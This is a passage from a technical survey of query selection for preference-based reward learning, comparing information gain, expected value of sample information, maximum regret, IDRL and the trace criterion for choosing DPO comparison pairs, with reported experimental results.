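If the agent has no idea which photographs the user prefers, the answer about photographs gives 1 bit, almost 90 times as much as the answer about the files. An agent that maximizes information gain would therefore ask about photographs, which has an EVSI of zero, and skip the question about the files, which has an EVSI of 1.008 units. If the user answers correctly only 90% of the time, the question about the files gives 0.0025 bits and the question about photographs gives 0.53, so the ratio is even larger.

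Volume removal also favors the question about the photographs, which scores 0.5, compared with 0.002 for the question about the files. Under D-optimal design, the two questions would tie if each changed one feature by the same amount and the agent had not yet asked about either feature.

The loss of 1,000 units from deleting a file that the user needs doesn't appear in any of these formulas. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so an unlikely possibility adds little to it, however bad the outcome would be. The designer could avoid the problem here by measuring only the agent's uncertainty about whether the user needs the files, which would give the question about photographs a score of zero. But this requires the designer to know which uncertainties matter to the decision, so the criterion is no longer generic.

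### When information is the whole payoff

Information gain is exactly the right score for one kind of decision. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, Bernardo (1979) considered a scientist who has to choose an experiment but has no clear idea how useful the results will be, and showed that choosing the most informative experiment is a special case of maximizing expected utility, in which the scientist's decision is what to report about the world.

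Van Rooy explains the argument with a weather forecaster. People complain more about a storm that the forecaster missed than about one that never came, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. A client who wants honest forecasts could pay according to a scoring rule that meets two conditions:

- The forecaster does best, on average, by reporting their actual probabilities.
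- The payment depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

Bernardo proved that the payment must have the form *A* log *p* + *B* if it varies smoothly and there are more than two possible outcomes. Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, *A* is a positive constant, and *B* may depend on the outcome but not on the forecast. If *B* is zero, an honest forecaster expects to earn −*A* times the entropy of their beliefs. Any other *B* adds the same amount on average, whether or not the forecaster gets new information. So the EVSI of a question is *A* times its information gain.

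The photograph example gives the same result. Suppose the agent's only task is to report the user's tastes, and its reward is log₂ *p*. If it reports 50% for each kind of photograph, its reward is −1. After the user answers, it can report 100% for the right kind and get 0, so asking the question raises its reward by 1. Asking about the files would raise its expected reward by only 0.011, so the photograph question is better for this task.

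This is a good argument for information gain when nobody knows what the system will use its knowledge for, as when developers build a reward function for many later tasks. It is much weaker for an agent about to delete a folder, because the agent's next decision is already known.

The second condition on the payment is also open to question. A blog post with the same title as Bernardo's paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, calls it reasonable but harder to motivate than the first. Under this condition, a system gets no credit for putting probability close to the true value. Suppose a woman would accept a 2% risk of miscarriage to learn her test result. A system that puts most of its probability on 3% can score just as badly as one that puts it on 60%, although the first would probably give her much better advice.

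The argument also depends on the answer model. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that information gain uses this model twice, once to predict the answers and again to update on them. If the model is wrong, the most promising questions may teach the agent very little. For example, if the agent expects a truthful answer about photographs but the user clicks at random, the agent becomes certain of something without evidence. EVSI uses the answer model in the same two places, so it has the same weakness.

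Abdulsamad and colleagues propose scoring each question by its information gain in the worst case, where the true model may differ from the assumed one by a limited amount. A number *α* between 0 and 1 expresses how much the designer trusts the assumed model. The score is close to ordinary information gain when *α* is near 1 and shrinks as *α* falls, until no question looks informative near 0. The system also raises the probability of each answer to the power *α* when it updates, so each answer changes its beliefs less. The designer has to choose *α* before seeing how people answer.

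### When one question is better for every decision

Sometimes one question is at least as good as another for every possible decision, so it doesn't matter which criterion the system uses. Blackwell studied when this happens in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called one experiment more informative than another if it lets the decision maker do at least as well in every decision problem.

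Checking every possible decision would be impossible, but Blackwell found a simpler condition. The first experiment is at least as useful for any decision if someone who knew only its result could imitate the second by adding random noise. Suppose one user answers a question correctly 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. If the agent flips one in eight of the first user's answers at random, they become exactly as reliable as the second user's. The agent could always add this noise itself, so the first user's answers must be at least as useful for any decision.

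Blackwell proved in 1951 that this condition is sufficient, and that it is necessary when there are two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein then extended the equivalence to more states for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed the restriction to finite outcomes.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent condition, from the statistician Morris DeGroot. The better experiment reduces expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty. (A measure is concave if a blend of two sets of beliefs is always at least as uncertain as the two are on average.) Entropy and EVPI are both concave measures, and the amounts by which a question is expected to reduce them are its information gain and its EVSI, respectively. So neither information gain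 nor EVSI can rank a question below one that is worse in Blackwell's sense.

Most pairs of questions don't meet the condition. For example, the agent can't add noise to an answer about photographs to get an answer about files, or vice versa. The answer about photographs is more useful for choosing a screen background, and the one about files for clearing out a folder. Any two questions about unrelated preferences fail the condition in the same way.

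Even two questions about the same thing can be impossible to rank. Suppose the agent could ask the user "Might you want these files again?" Everyone who needs the files says yes, but so do half of those who don't. Or it could ask "Can you name a file here that you still need?" Half of those who need the files can name one, and nobody else can. The table shows what each question is worth if deleting needed files means a loss of 1,000 units, as before, or 10,000.

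| Question | Information gain | EVSI if the loss is 1,000 | EVSI if the loss is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might you want these files again? | 0.001 bits | 0.009 | 0.999 |
| Can you name a file here that you still need? | 0.005 bits | 0.504 | 0 |

With the smaller loss, the agent plans to delete the files, so it needs an answer that could prevent a mistaken deletion, such as the user naming a file. With the larger loss, it plans to archive them, so it needs an answer that would make deletion safe. A user who says they will never want the files again gives that answer, but a user who can't name a file doesn't, because they may have forgotten one. The second question has the higher information gain in both cases. Any score that ignores the size of the loss must rank the questions the same way in both cases, so it ranks them wrongly in at least one.

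### Scaling up to larger reward functions

Bıyık and colleagues' robots had only a few weights to learn, but developers now usually represent reward functions with neural networks. Recent work has made generic criteria practical for larger problems and cut the number of questions they need.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues combine D-optimal design with randomised exploration. Their system works in rounds:

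1. It fits a reward function to the answers so far, then adds random noise to the weights, with more noise where it knows less.
2. It trains a policy on the noisy reward function and pairs a trajectory from this policy with one from a reference policy.
3. It repeats the first two steps without asking anyone anything, until the pairs it has collected would increase the determinant by a set proportion.
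4. It uses D-optimal design to choose which pairs to show people, and stops adding pairs once they are as informative as the full collection would have been.

The system needs a planner to produce the trajectories, but not to score them. The trajectories come from policies that would be nearly optimal under some plausible reward function, so the system rarely asks about behaviour that nobody would want, and its questions are less generic than you'd expect from the formula.

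The researchers tested it on a simulated task in which a cart has to balance a pole, and they generated the answers from the task's built-in reward. Over 10 runs, the version with D-optimal design performed best and needed far fewer comparisons than the versions without it. This reduction isn't guaranteed on every problem, because in the theoretical worst case the number of questions still has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers also note that they tested only simple control tasks and used no real human answers.

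*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested a related idea on a small language model with 70 million parameters, using another AI model in place of human annotators. One response in each pair was the one rated best by a reward function sampled from the system's current beliefs. Depending on a setting, the system chose the other response because the comparison was uncertain, because the response's predicted quality was high, or for a mixture of both. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.6% of new comparisons correctly when the system chose by uncertainty alone, against 56.1% with random pairs. In a second experiment, with 3,500 comparisons, these figures were 58.7% and 54.9%, but choosing by predicted quality alone reached 63.5%. The second experiment was run only once, so it is only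 weak evidence that reducing uncertainty matters less once the reward model is fairly accurate.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method for using information gain with neural networks. The information gain formula needs a sample of plausible reward functions, which is difficult to draw when each function has thousands of parameters. Many developers train several separate networks and use those as the sample, but this is slow. PreferenceEKF first trains one network on a small set of comparisons and finds the 200 directions in which its parameters changed most. It then tracks uncertainty only along those directions. After each answer, it updates its estimates with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, so it doesn't have to retrain on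 the earlier answers. It can then draw 100 reward functions with little computation and use them to score the next questions.

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, spinning a pen and finding a way through a maze. Each method could ask 60 questions, and the answers came from a formula based on the true reward and included some mistakes. PreferenceEKF predicted new comparisons at least as well as the other methods. It was about 5 times as fast as training separate networks and over 40 times as fast as the slowest method. They also tried two other generic scores for choosing questions, but information gain was the only one with which all five methods did at least as well as they did with random questions. None of the methods predicted answers well when the comparisons came from a crowd of real people, whose preferences differed.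 Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

They then trained policies on the learned reward functions. Although some methods had predicted people's choices better than others, the policies all performed about equally well, and matched or came close to policies trained on the true reward. On these tasks, the extra accuracy made little difference to what the system did.

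## Learning a reward only as far as it affects behaviour

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a robot can often act well for a person without knowing exactly what they value. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (training a policy by trial and error to earn reward) used this observation to develop rules for choosing questions. Their methods update beliefs after each answer, as the generic methods do, but score questions by what the answers would show about behaviour.

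### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines two ways in which reward functions can be equivalent. They may rank all policies in the same order, or they may only agree on which policies are optimal. Suppose one user values deleting some files at 10, archiving them at 8 and leaving them alone at 5. Another also values deletion at 10, but archiving at 5 and leaving the files alone at 8. An agent that only has to pick the best of the three options can treat these users alike, because both prefer deletion. If deletion might be blocked, the agent also needs to know each user's second choice, which is archiving for the first user and leaving the files alone for the second.

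Both kinds of equivalence depend on the environment. Two sets of preferences that lead to the same route through one building may lead to different routes through another.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, measured how errors in a simulated self-driving car's reward function affect its path. They compared 3,000 random sets of weights for the function's features with one user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths almost all took one of a few values, which suggests that the car had only a few distinct best paths to choose from. The answers to many questions about the weights would therefore not have changed how it drove.

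In earlier work, Wilde and Kulić's group divided the possible weights into regions that share a best path, and asked questions that ruled out as many regions as possible. This was sometimes slow, because in some cases no question could rule out more than a few regions. The method also treated all regions alike, even if the best paths in two of them were almost equally good. So the group switched to a score based on how much the person would lose.

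### Asking about the costliest confusion

The maximum-regret rule looks for two plausible reward functions that it would be costly to mistake for each other. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be two candidates, and let *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ be the best behaviour under each. In the form that later papers use, the pair's score is

$$P(r_1)\,P(r_2)\,\big[\,r_1(\xi_1) - r_1(\xi_2) + r_2(\xi_2) - r_2(\xi_1)\,\big]$$

The first difference in the bracket is what a person with reward function *r*₁ loses if the robot acts on *r*₂. The second is the loss from the opposite mistake. The robot then works as follows:

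1. It samples a set of possible weights and finds the best path for each.
2. It scores every pair of weights and picks the pair with the highest score.
3. It shows the person the two best paths for that pair and asks which they prefer.
4. It updates its beliefs and goes back to the second step. After the last question, it follows the path that is best for its average weights.

In the example of the old files, deleting files that the user needs loses 1,008 units compared with archiving them, and archiving files that the user doesn't need loses 2. With a 0.1% chance that the user needs them, the score is 0.001 × 0.999 × 1,010, or about 1.01. Two reward functions that differ only in whether the user prefers photographs of the sea or of mountains lead to the same action, so that pair scores zero. The rule weights each loss by its probability, whereas minimax regret ignores probabilities.

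Wilde and colleagues compared the rule with Bıyık and colleagues' information-gain method in three simulated tasks, with 10 questions per run and 200 runs per task. The results depended on how many features the robot had to learn about:

- **Driving with four features.** Information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the two methods ended with equally good paths. Maximum regret was ahead between the second and eighth questions.
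- **Driving with extra features,** such as acceleration and sideways movement. After 10 questions, the median path under information gain was still about 5% worse than the best one. Under maximum regret, the average error was close to zero after eight.
- **A mobile robot crossing a building** with 18 areas that the user might want it to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. After eight, information gain had found it in at least half of the runs, but its average error was still about 15%. Neither method learned the weights well.

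The questions chosen by maximum regret were also easier to answer, because two paths are usually easy to tell apart when mistaking one for the other would matter a lot. In the first driving task, the simulated user picked the better option 94% of the time under maximum regret and 84% under information gain.

These results come entirely from simulated users, some with odd preferences, such as wanting the car not to follow the road. In a later comparison by another group, the rule performed worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. That group couldn't work out why because it had no access to the original code.

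### Asking what separates two good policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) contains the later comparison and presents a more flexible method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL). The maximum regret method always asks the person to compare two complete behaviours, while IDRL can also use other questions, such as asking for a rating of a single situation.

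The paper explains the idea with a robot that collects food for someone. The robot can move only four steps, walls block some of its routes, and it doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods: a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, whereas a generic method would ask about all four foods.

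To find such questions automatically, the robot first needs a short list of policies that might be best. It samples a reward function from its beliefs, finds the best policy for it, and repeats this a few times. This is called Thompson sampling. Writing *G*(*π*) for the total reward that policy *π* would earn, the robot then takes two steps:

$$(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\, \pi'} \; H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\big)$$

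$$q^* = \arg\max_{q} \; IG\big(q;\; G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)\big)$$

First, the method picks the two policies whose difference in total reward it is most uncertain about. Then it asks the question whose answer should be most informative about that difference. The cherry adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels out of the difference, and a question about it scores zero.

Lindner and colleagues have the robot learn the difference in reward between policies, rather than the more obvious target of which policy is best, for two reasons. To learn which is best, the robot would have to track a probability for every possible policy, and it would waste questions on deciding between policies that are almost equally good. Using the difference in reward avoids the second problem. In their main version, beliefs about rewards follow a bell curve, and the entropy of a bell curve grows with its width.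 A pair of policies that might differ by 100 units therefore counts for more than a pair that might differ by 1. So this entropy depends on how much reward is at stake, unlike the entropy of beliefs about the reward function.

In the driving simulator, IDRL found better policies than the other methods, but its lead over information gain was small. That lead was much larger in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows how far the final policies for two robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", fell short of the best ones after 20 questions.

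| Method | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, policy list updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, policy list updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

The generic methods spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL's questions were first about places near the start, then about places further along as its policy learned to reach them. Its reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall, and in smaller test environments it was usually less accurate.

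Looking for high rewards isn't enough either. Expected improvement does this by asking about whatever might beat the best rating so far. Lindner and colleagues built a small environment with a fork in the path. Every place on one branch is worth 0.8. The other branch has one place worth more than 0.8, but its average is lower. The robot can't stay in the best place, so it should take the first branch. A method that looks for the highest reward learns about that best place instead of which branch is better on average.

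The evidence from harder tasks is mixed. The researchers tested IDRL with a neural network as the reward model on eight standard movement tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using 1,400 simulated comparisons in each. On average, IDRL learned good policies faster than the other methods. It clearly outperformed them on a hopping robot and did about as well on a walking one, but on a running robot it did worse than choosing questions at random. The researchers suspect that much of this variation came from which questions were available to IDRL.

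### Choosing what two reward functions must agree on

A developer may want a reward function that ranks many behaviours correctly, or one that still works after a move from a simulator to a real robot, rather than one that only identifies the best behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer specify what matters through an alignment measure *f*(*r*, *r*′), which is high when two reward functions agree in that respect.

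Ideally, the robot would choose questions that make its learned reward function agree with the true one. It doesn't know the true one, but any function drawn from its beliefs might be it. So it scores a question by how well two reward functions drawn from its updated beliefs would agree with each other, on average over the possible answers:

$$\text{Score}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\; \mathbb{E}_{r,\, r' \sim b_y}\big[f(r, r')\big]$$

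Drawing new samples for every possible answer to every possible question would be slow. By Bayes' rule, the same score is equal to

$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r,\, r' \sim b}\big[P(y \mid r)\,P(y \mid r')\,f(r, r')\big]}{P(y)}$$

All the samples now come from the current beliefs *b*, so the robot can draw one set and use it to score every question. A pair of reward functions counts heavily towards an answer's score if both predict that answer.

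Information gain is a special case. If *f* is the logarithm of the probability that the robot would give to *r* after the answer, the score is minus the expected entropy of its updated beliefs, and the question with the highest score is the one with the highest information gain. This *f* ignores *r*′, so it isn't really a measure of agreement. It rewards certainty about every parameter, whether or not the parameter affects behaviour.

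Ellis and colleagues identify three situations in which it is wasteful to choose questions by information gain about the reward's parameters. Many parameter values may lead to the same best behaviour. Some parameters may affect only a few of the behaviours the robot has to compare, but information gain gives them the same weight as the rest. The robot may also learn in one setting and work in another, where different parameters matter.

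They tested three alignment measures. The log-likelihood measure checks whether each reward function predicts the choices that the other would make. EPIC is a distance between reward functions that ignores differences which can't affect the best policy. The third, called ρ-projection, compares how strongly two reward functions favour each behaviour on a list. All three tests involved a move to a new setting, with simulated answers:

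- **Artificial data.** Behaviours had 15 features, and 10 of them took a different range of values in the new setting. Log-likelihood and ρ-projection both beat information gain.
- **A feeding robot.** A robot arm had to learn where a patient wanted the spoon. It asked its questions on one model of arm, and the developers wanted a reward function for another. All three measures beat information gain.
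- **Online writing.** The system learned what counts as good writing from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum. Log-likelihood and ρ-projection won again.

The improvement over information gain was as large as 85%. Optimizing a measure directly mostly gave the best results on that measure. But in the writing test, optimizing log-likelihood eventually gave better results on the ρ-projection measure than optimizing ρ-projection itself. The researchers suggest that this may be because the system picks questions one at a time. They scored the learned reward functions but didn't check whether a robot trained on them would behave better.

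### From every parameter to the best action

The alignment measure puts the different criteria for comparing two reward functions on one scale. The strictest criterion requires them to match in every parameter. A looser one requires only that they rank behaviours in the same order, and the loosest requires only that they have the same best action.

Measures that compare rankings of behaviours are also useful outside query selection. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for checking a reward function against a person's preferences. It ranges from 1, if the reward function and the person rank behaviours identically, to −1, if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

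The example of the old files shows how the choice of measure affects which question the agent picks. Suppose again that the agent can ask about the files or the photographs, and that the user always answers correctly. The table shows how much each question raises average agreement. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| What two reward functions must agree on | Asking about photographs | Asking about the files |
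|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| The order of both pairs of options, counted equally | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| The best thing to do with the files | 0 | 0.002 |
| The same, with each disagreement counted by the reward it loses | 0 | 1.009 |

Only the last two rows favour the question about the files. If the agent just counts disagreements, the question looks nearly worthless, and even a small penalty for asking would rule it out. If the agent counts the loss from each disagreement, the question is worth about 1 unit. Targeting the best action is therefore not enough to make an agent consider the stakes, and the designer has to build them into the measure.

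The same range exists in other fields where researchers must choose which measurements to make because each takes substantial resources. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) lists established rules for learning about an unknown function. Some are for learning all its parameters, some for finding the location of its highest point, and some for finding only the height of that point.

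### What a targeted method has to know

Targeted methods ask fewer questions, but they need more computation and assume more about the task. To use maximum regret, the robot has to run a planner for every reward function it samples. In the driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues used 200 sets of weights. Their planner sometimes returned a poor path, so they had to keep a table of sampled paths and swap in a better one where they could.

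IDRL needs a good list of candidate policies, because if a good policy is missing, the robot may never ask the question that would reveal it. Keeping the list up to date is slow. The full method took about 40 hours on each corridor task, while the generic methods took two or three. Updating the list only once reduced this to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but made the policies worse, as the table above shows. The extra computing is worthwhile if an hour of a person's time costs far more than an hour of computing.

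*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a simpler way to target questions. It points out that many methods ask people about behaviour that the robot's current policy would hardly ever produce. The answers may improve the reward model as a whole but do little to train the policy. The paper proposes asking only about behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce, which requires no list of rivals. The risk is that a robot with a poor policy will ask detailed questions about poor behaviour.

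For the log-likelihood and ρ-projection measures, Ellis and colleagues' method needs a representative sample of the situations in which the robot will use what it learns, but it doesn't need a planner. For the feeding robot, the sample consisted of examples of the second arm's movements. A developer who doesn't know where a reward function will be used can't supply such a sample, and this is the situation information gain was designed for.

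Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL, which aims at a good policy in a single environment, might not be the best way to learn a reward function that generalizes. Wilde and colleagues have some evidence against this concern. They tested many estimates of users' weights in new traffic situations. The error in the car's path in the original situation predicted its error in the new ones much better than the error in the weights did, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.28. With the extra driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

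But neither error predicted anything for the robot crossing a building. Speed and distance from other cars matter in any traffic, so a car that gets them right once will probably get them right again. Learning that someone wants the robot to avoid the loading bay, however, doesn't show whether it should avoid the canteen, so a robot that asked only about its first route has no useful information for a second.

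### What researchers have added since 2025

The methods so far have been tested in experiments but have few guarantees. Ellis and colleagues' rule has a guarantee only if each new question adds less than the one before, in a precise sense, and common scores don't meet that condition. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result for a robot that learns from demonstrations. The robot chooses a starting point, and an expert who sometimes makes mistakes shows it what to do from there.

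For each state and each alternative action, the method labels the robot's current choice as correct, approximately correct or not correct, depending on how much reward the robot would lose by not taking the alternative. It then picks the starting point where a demonstration should give the most information about these labels. The aim is a policy whose regret is below a limit *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

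The proof first shows that if no policy meets the target yet, the robot has a real chance of making a serious mistake in some state. The expert's action there depends on whether the robot's choice is right, so watching the expert gives at least a minimum amount of information. Because the robot starts with finite uncertainty, it must reach the target after a finite number of demonstrations on average. The limit on that number is very loose, though. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions per square and *δ* = 0.1, it is more than two billion demonstrations.

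Real performance was much better, and the experiments help show when targeting is worthwhile. On a 10 × 10 grid where the robot could start from only two squares, a targeted score brought regret to zero within 50 demonstrations, and information gain about the reward did clearly worse. The targeted score gave more weight to squares that the robot's policy would visit often, and without this weighting it did no better than information gain. On an 8 × 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the targeted and generic scores performed about equally well, because every square mattered and learning to act well meant learning nearly the whole reward function.

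The methods above treat asking as separate from acting, but sometimes each measurement has consequences of its own. Li and colleagues account for this with a score that takes the information gained about a quantity the designer has chosen, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts the expected regret from the outcome. In a monitoring task where readings guided a later response, using this score reduced the risk of a bad decision by up to 39% compared with greedy sampling, though the designer still has to choose the right quantity.

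In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) target questions by changing the robot's prior while keeping the same rule for choosing questions. People who demonstrate a task tend to attend to some features and neglect others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. The robot identifies which features were poorly conveyed by the demonstrations and discards what it had concluded about them. It also assumes that features irrelevant to the task have almost no weight. When it then chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it asks about the neglected features because its uncertainty is concentrated there.

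In simulation, this gave results 13% better than standard information gain after five questions, and 30.8% better in the most favourable case. It also beat a method that kept the original prior and scored questions only by how much they revealed about the neglected features. Targeted questions are less useful if the robot starts out confident in a mistaken belief, because it has to use its first questions to correct that belief.

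The same experiments show how targeting can go wrong. When the robot wrongly decided that the demonstrations had neglected a feature, it threw away good information and began with a worse reward function. The researchers also told people which feature to focus on when answering. In a study with 12 participants, this made the questions easier and the learned reward more accurate after 10 questions. In simulations with one neglected feature, however, the benefit peaked early and then declined. The answers taught the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritize the feature over everything else.

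Generic information gain is still a standard choice. Zhou and Biyik (2026) call it the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters. But they note that PreferenceEKF, their method for neural networks, works with any score calculated from samples of reward functions. This includes the score from Ellis and colleagues, who had left reward models with many parameters to future work.

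## Choosing which language-model answers people should compare

Developers who train language models on human preferences also have to choose questions, and they have far more to choose from. A model can write another response to a prompt in seconds, but each label takes a person's time. Developers usually generate a few responses to each prompt, often only two, and ask annotators to compare them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating more responses and sending annotators only the most useful pairs. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs, so 1,000 prompts make 28,000. Developers often have to choose pairs before they see any labels, because it is easier to give annotators a whole batch at once.

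### The objective of preference training

Write *π*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*. Developers usually look for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty, scaled by *β*, for differing from the starting model *π*₀. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the response probabilities have changed.

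The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If *β* is 1, a response with 1 more unit of reward than another becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before. The relationship also works in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward function, the change in a response's probability reveals its reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt:

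$$\text{reward} = \beta \log \frac{\text{new probability}}{\text{original probability}} + \text{constant}$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the constant cancels out. It then adjusts the language model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Developers don't have to fit a separate reward model first.

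### Scoring comparisons by their effect on the final model

Han and colleagues treat the choice of pairs as a sampling design, which gives every possible pair a probability. The developers draw *n* pairs from the design, collect labels for them and train the model with DPO. The best design is the one that leads to the highest *J*.

To find it, they describe each response by a list of features, which can be the numbers that a language model uses internally to represent text. (Liu and colleagues give the length of this list as 4,096 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters.) The score then depends on two matrices. The first measures what the comparisons cover. If *g* is the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, multiplied by *β*, then

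$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs} \sim D}\big[g g^\top\big]$$

The more the chosen pairs differ in some feature, the more accurately the model estimates how much people care about it. After *n* labels, the expected squared errors are roughly proportional to the inverse of this matrix, divided by *n*.

The second matrix, *I*, measures how much each error matters. In the simplest version, it records how much the model's own responses to the same prompt vary in each feature. If they all have about the same value for some feature, a small error in its weight hardly changes which responses the model gives. Multiplying the errors by their importance and adding them up gives the trace criterion, which the best design minimizes:

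$$\text{expected loss in } J \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\, \Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

The dagger marks a form of the inverse that leaves out anything no comparison could reveal.

Han and colleagues prove that, once there are enough labels, the DPO-trained model very probably falls short of the best possible *J* by at most a constant times this quantity. They also prove that no other method of learning from the same comparisons can bring the average shortfall below a smaller constant times the same quantity. Apart from the constants, halving the trace helps as much as doubling the number of labels.

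Both matrices can depend on the best policy's parameters, which nobody knows in advance, so the developers use the starting model's parameters instead. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting design is within a factor of the best one, and that this factor depends on how far the best policy is from the starting model.

### The difference from D-optimal design

D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the first matrix and has no counterpart to *I*, so it does not account for whether an error would affect the model's responses.

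Suppose responses have only two features, length and formality, and each comparison changes one of them by 1 unit. (These numbers are invented, and *β* is 1.) The starting model's responses vary a lot in length, with a variance of 1, but little in formality, with a variance of 0.01. If a share *p* of the comparisons is about length, the trace criterion is

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{0.01}{1 - p}$$

D-optimal design splits the comparisons evenly, which gives a score of 2.02. The trace criterion puts about 91% of them on length, which lowers the score to 1.21. So 600 labels chosen this way should be about as good as 1,000 split evenly.

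Like D-optimal design, the trace criterion does not account for how predictable a label is. Han and colleagues' bounds include this effect in their constants, which can be large.

### Tests of the trace criterion

Han and colleagues first used artificial data that matched their assumptions. A design based on the starting model did almost as well as one based on the best policy, and both did much better than choosing pairs at random. The worst method favoured responses that the starting model was likely to give, and it hardly improved with more labels.

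They then trained GPT-2-large, an older language model, on film reviews from the website IMDb, using a sentiment classifier to supply the reward. In one test, they had 1,000 prompts with two responses each and chose 175 pairs. In another, they had 175 prompts with eight responses each and chose one pair per prompt. The baselines took the first 175 prompts in the first test and the first two responses to each prompt in the second. Over 30 runs of the first test and 80 of the second, the trace criterion produced models that earned more reward for the same amount of drift from the starting model.

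The largest test used 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on 50% or 60% of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses to 500 prompts with the responses the dataset's annotators had preferred. The model trained on pairs chosen by the trace criterion won more often with both amounts of training data, and at all three settings for how varied its responses were.

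The baseline in this test was the first 50% or 60% of the dataset. If the dataset isn't in random order, that portion may cover fewer kinds of prompt than a random sample would, which would make the baseline easier to beat. None of the language-model tests included D-optimal design, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from weighting errors by their effect on the policy.

### Asking about the least settled comparison

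Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to D-optimal design for a different reason. They want a reward model that predicts which response people prefer in every pair. D-optimal design accounts for how uncertain the model is about the difference in reward between two responses, but not for whether that difference could be zero.

The method calculates a lower and an upper confidence limit for each difference. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the method treats the better response as already identified. Otherwise, the pair's remaining uncertainty is the distance from zero to the nearer limit, which equals the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference. The method then asks people to compare the pair with the most remaining uncertainty. The table shows three invented examples.

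| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Confidence limits | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would choose A, although its sign is already settled. Uncertainty sampling, a common method that picks the estimate closest to zero, would choose C. Zhao and Jun's method chooses B.

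They show how many labels this can save in an example with *d* unrelated comparisons, where the difference in reward is 1 in all but one of them and a small number *ε* in the last. A method based only on margins of error spreads its questions almost evenly, so it needs on the order of *d*/*ε*² labels. Their method stops using questions on the easy pairs and needs on the order of *d* + 1/*ε*². With 100 comparisons and *ε* = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that the main term in the number of labels for a second, more complicated algorithm is close to the theoretical minimum, unless some pairs are so one-sided that the labels are almost certain.

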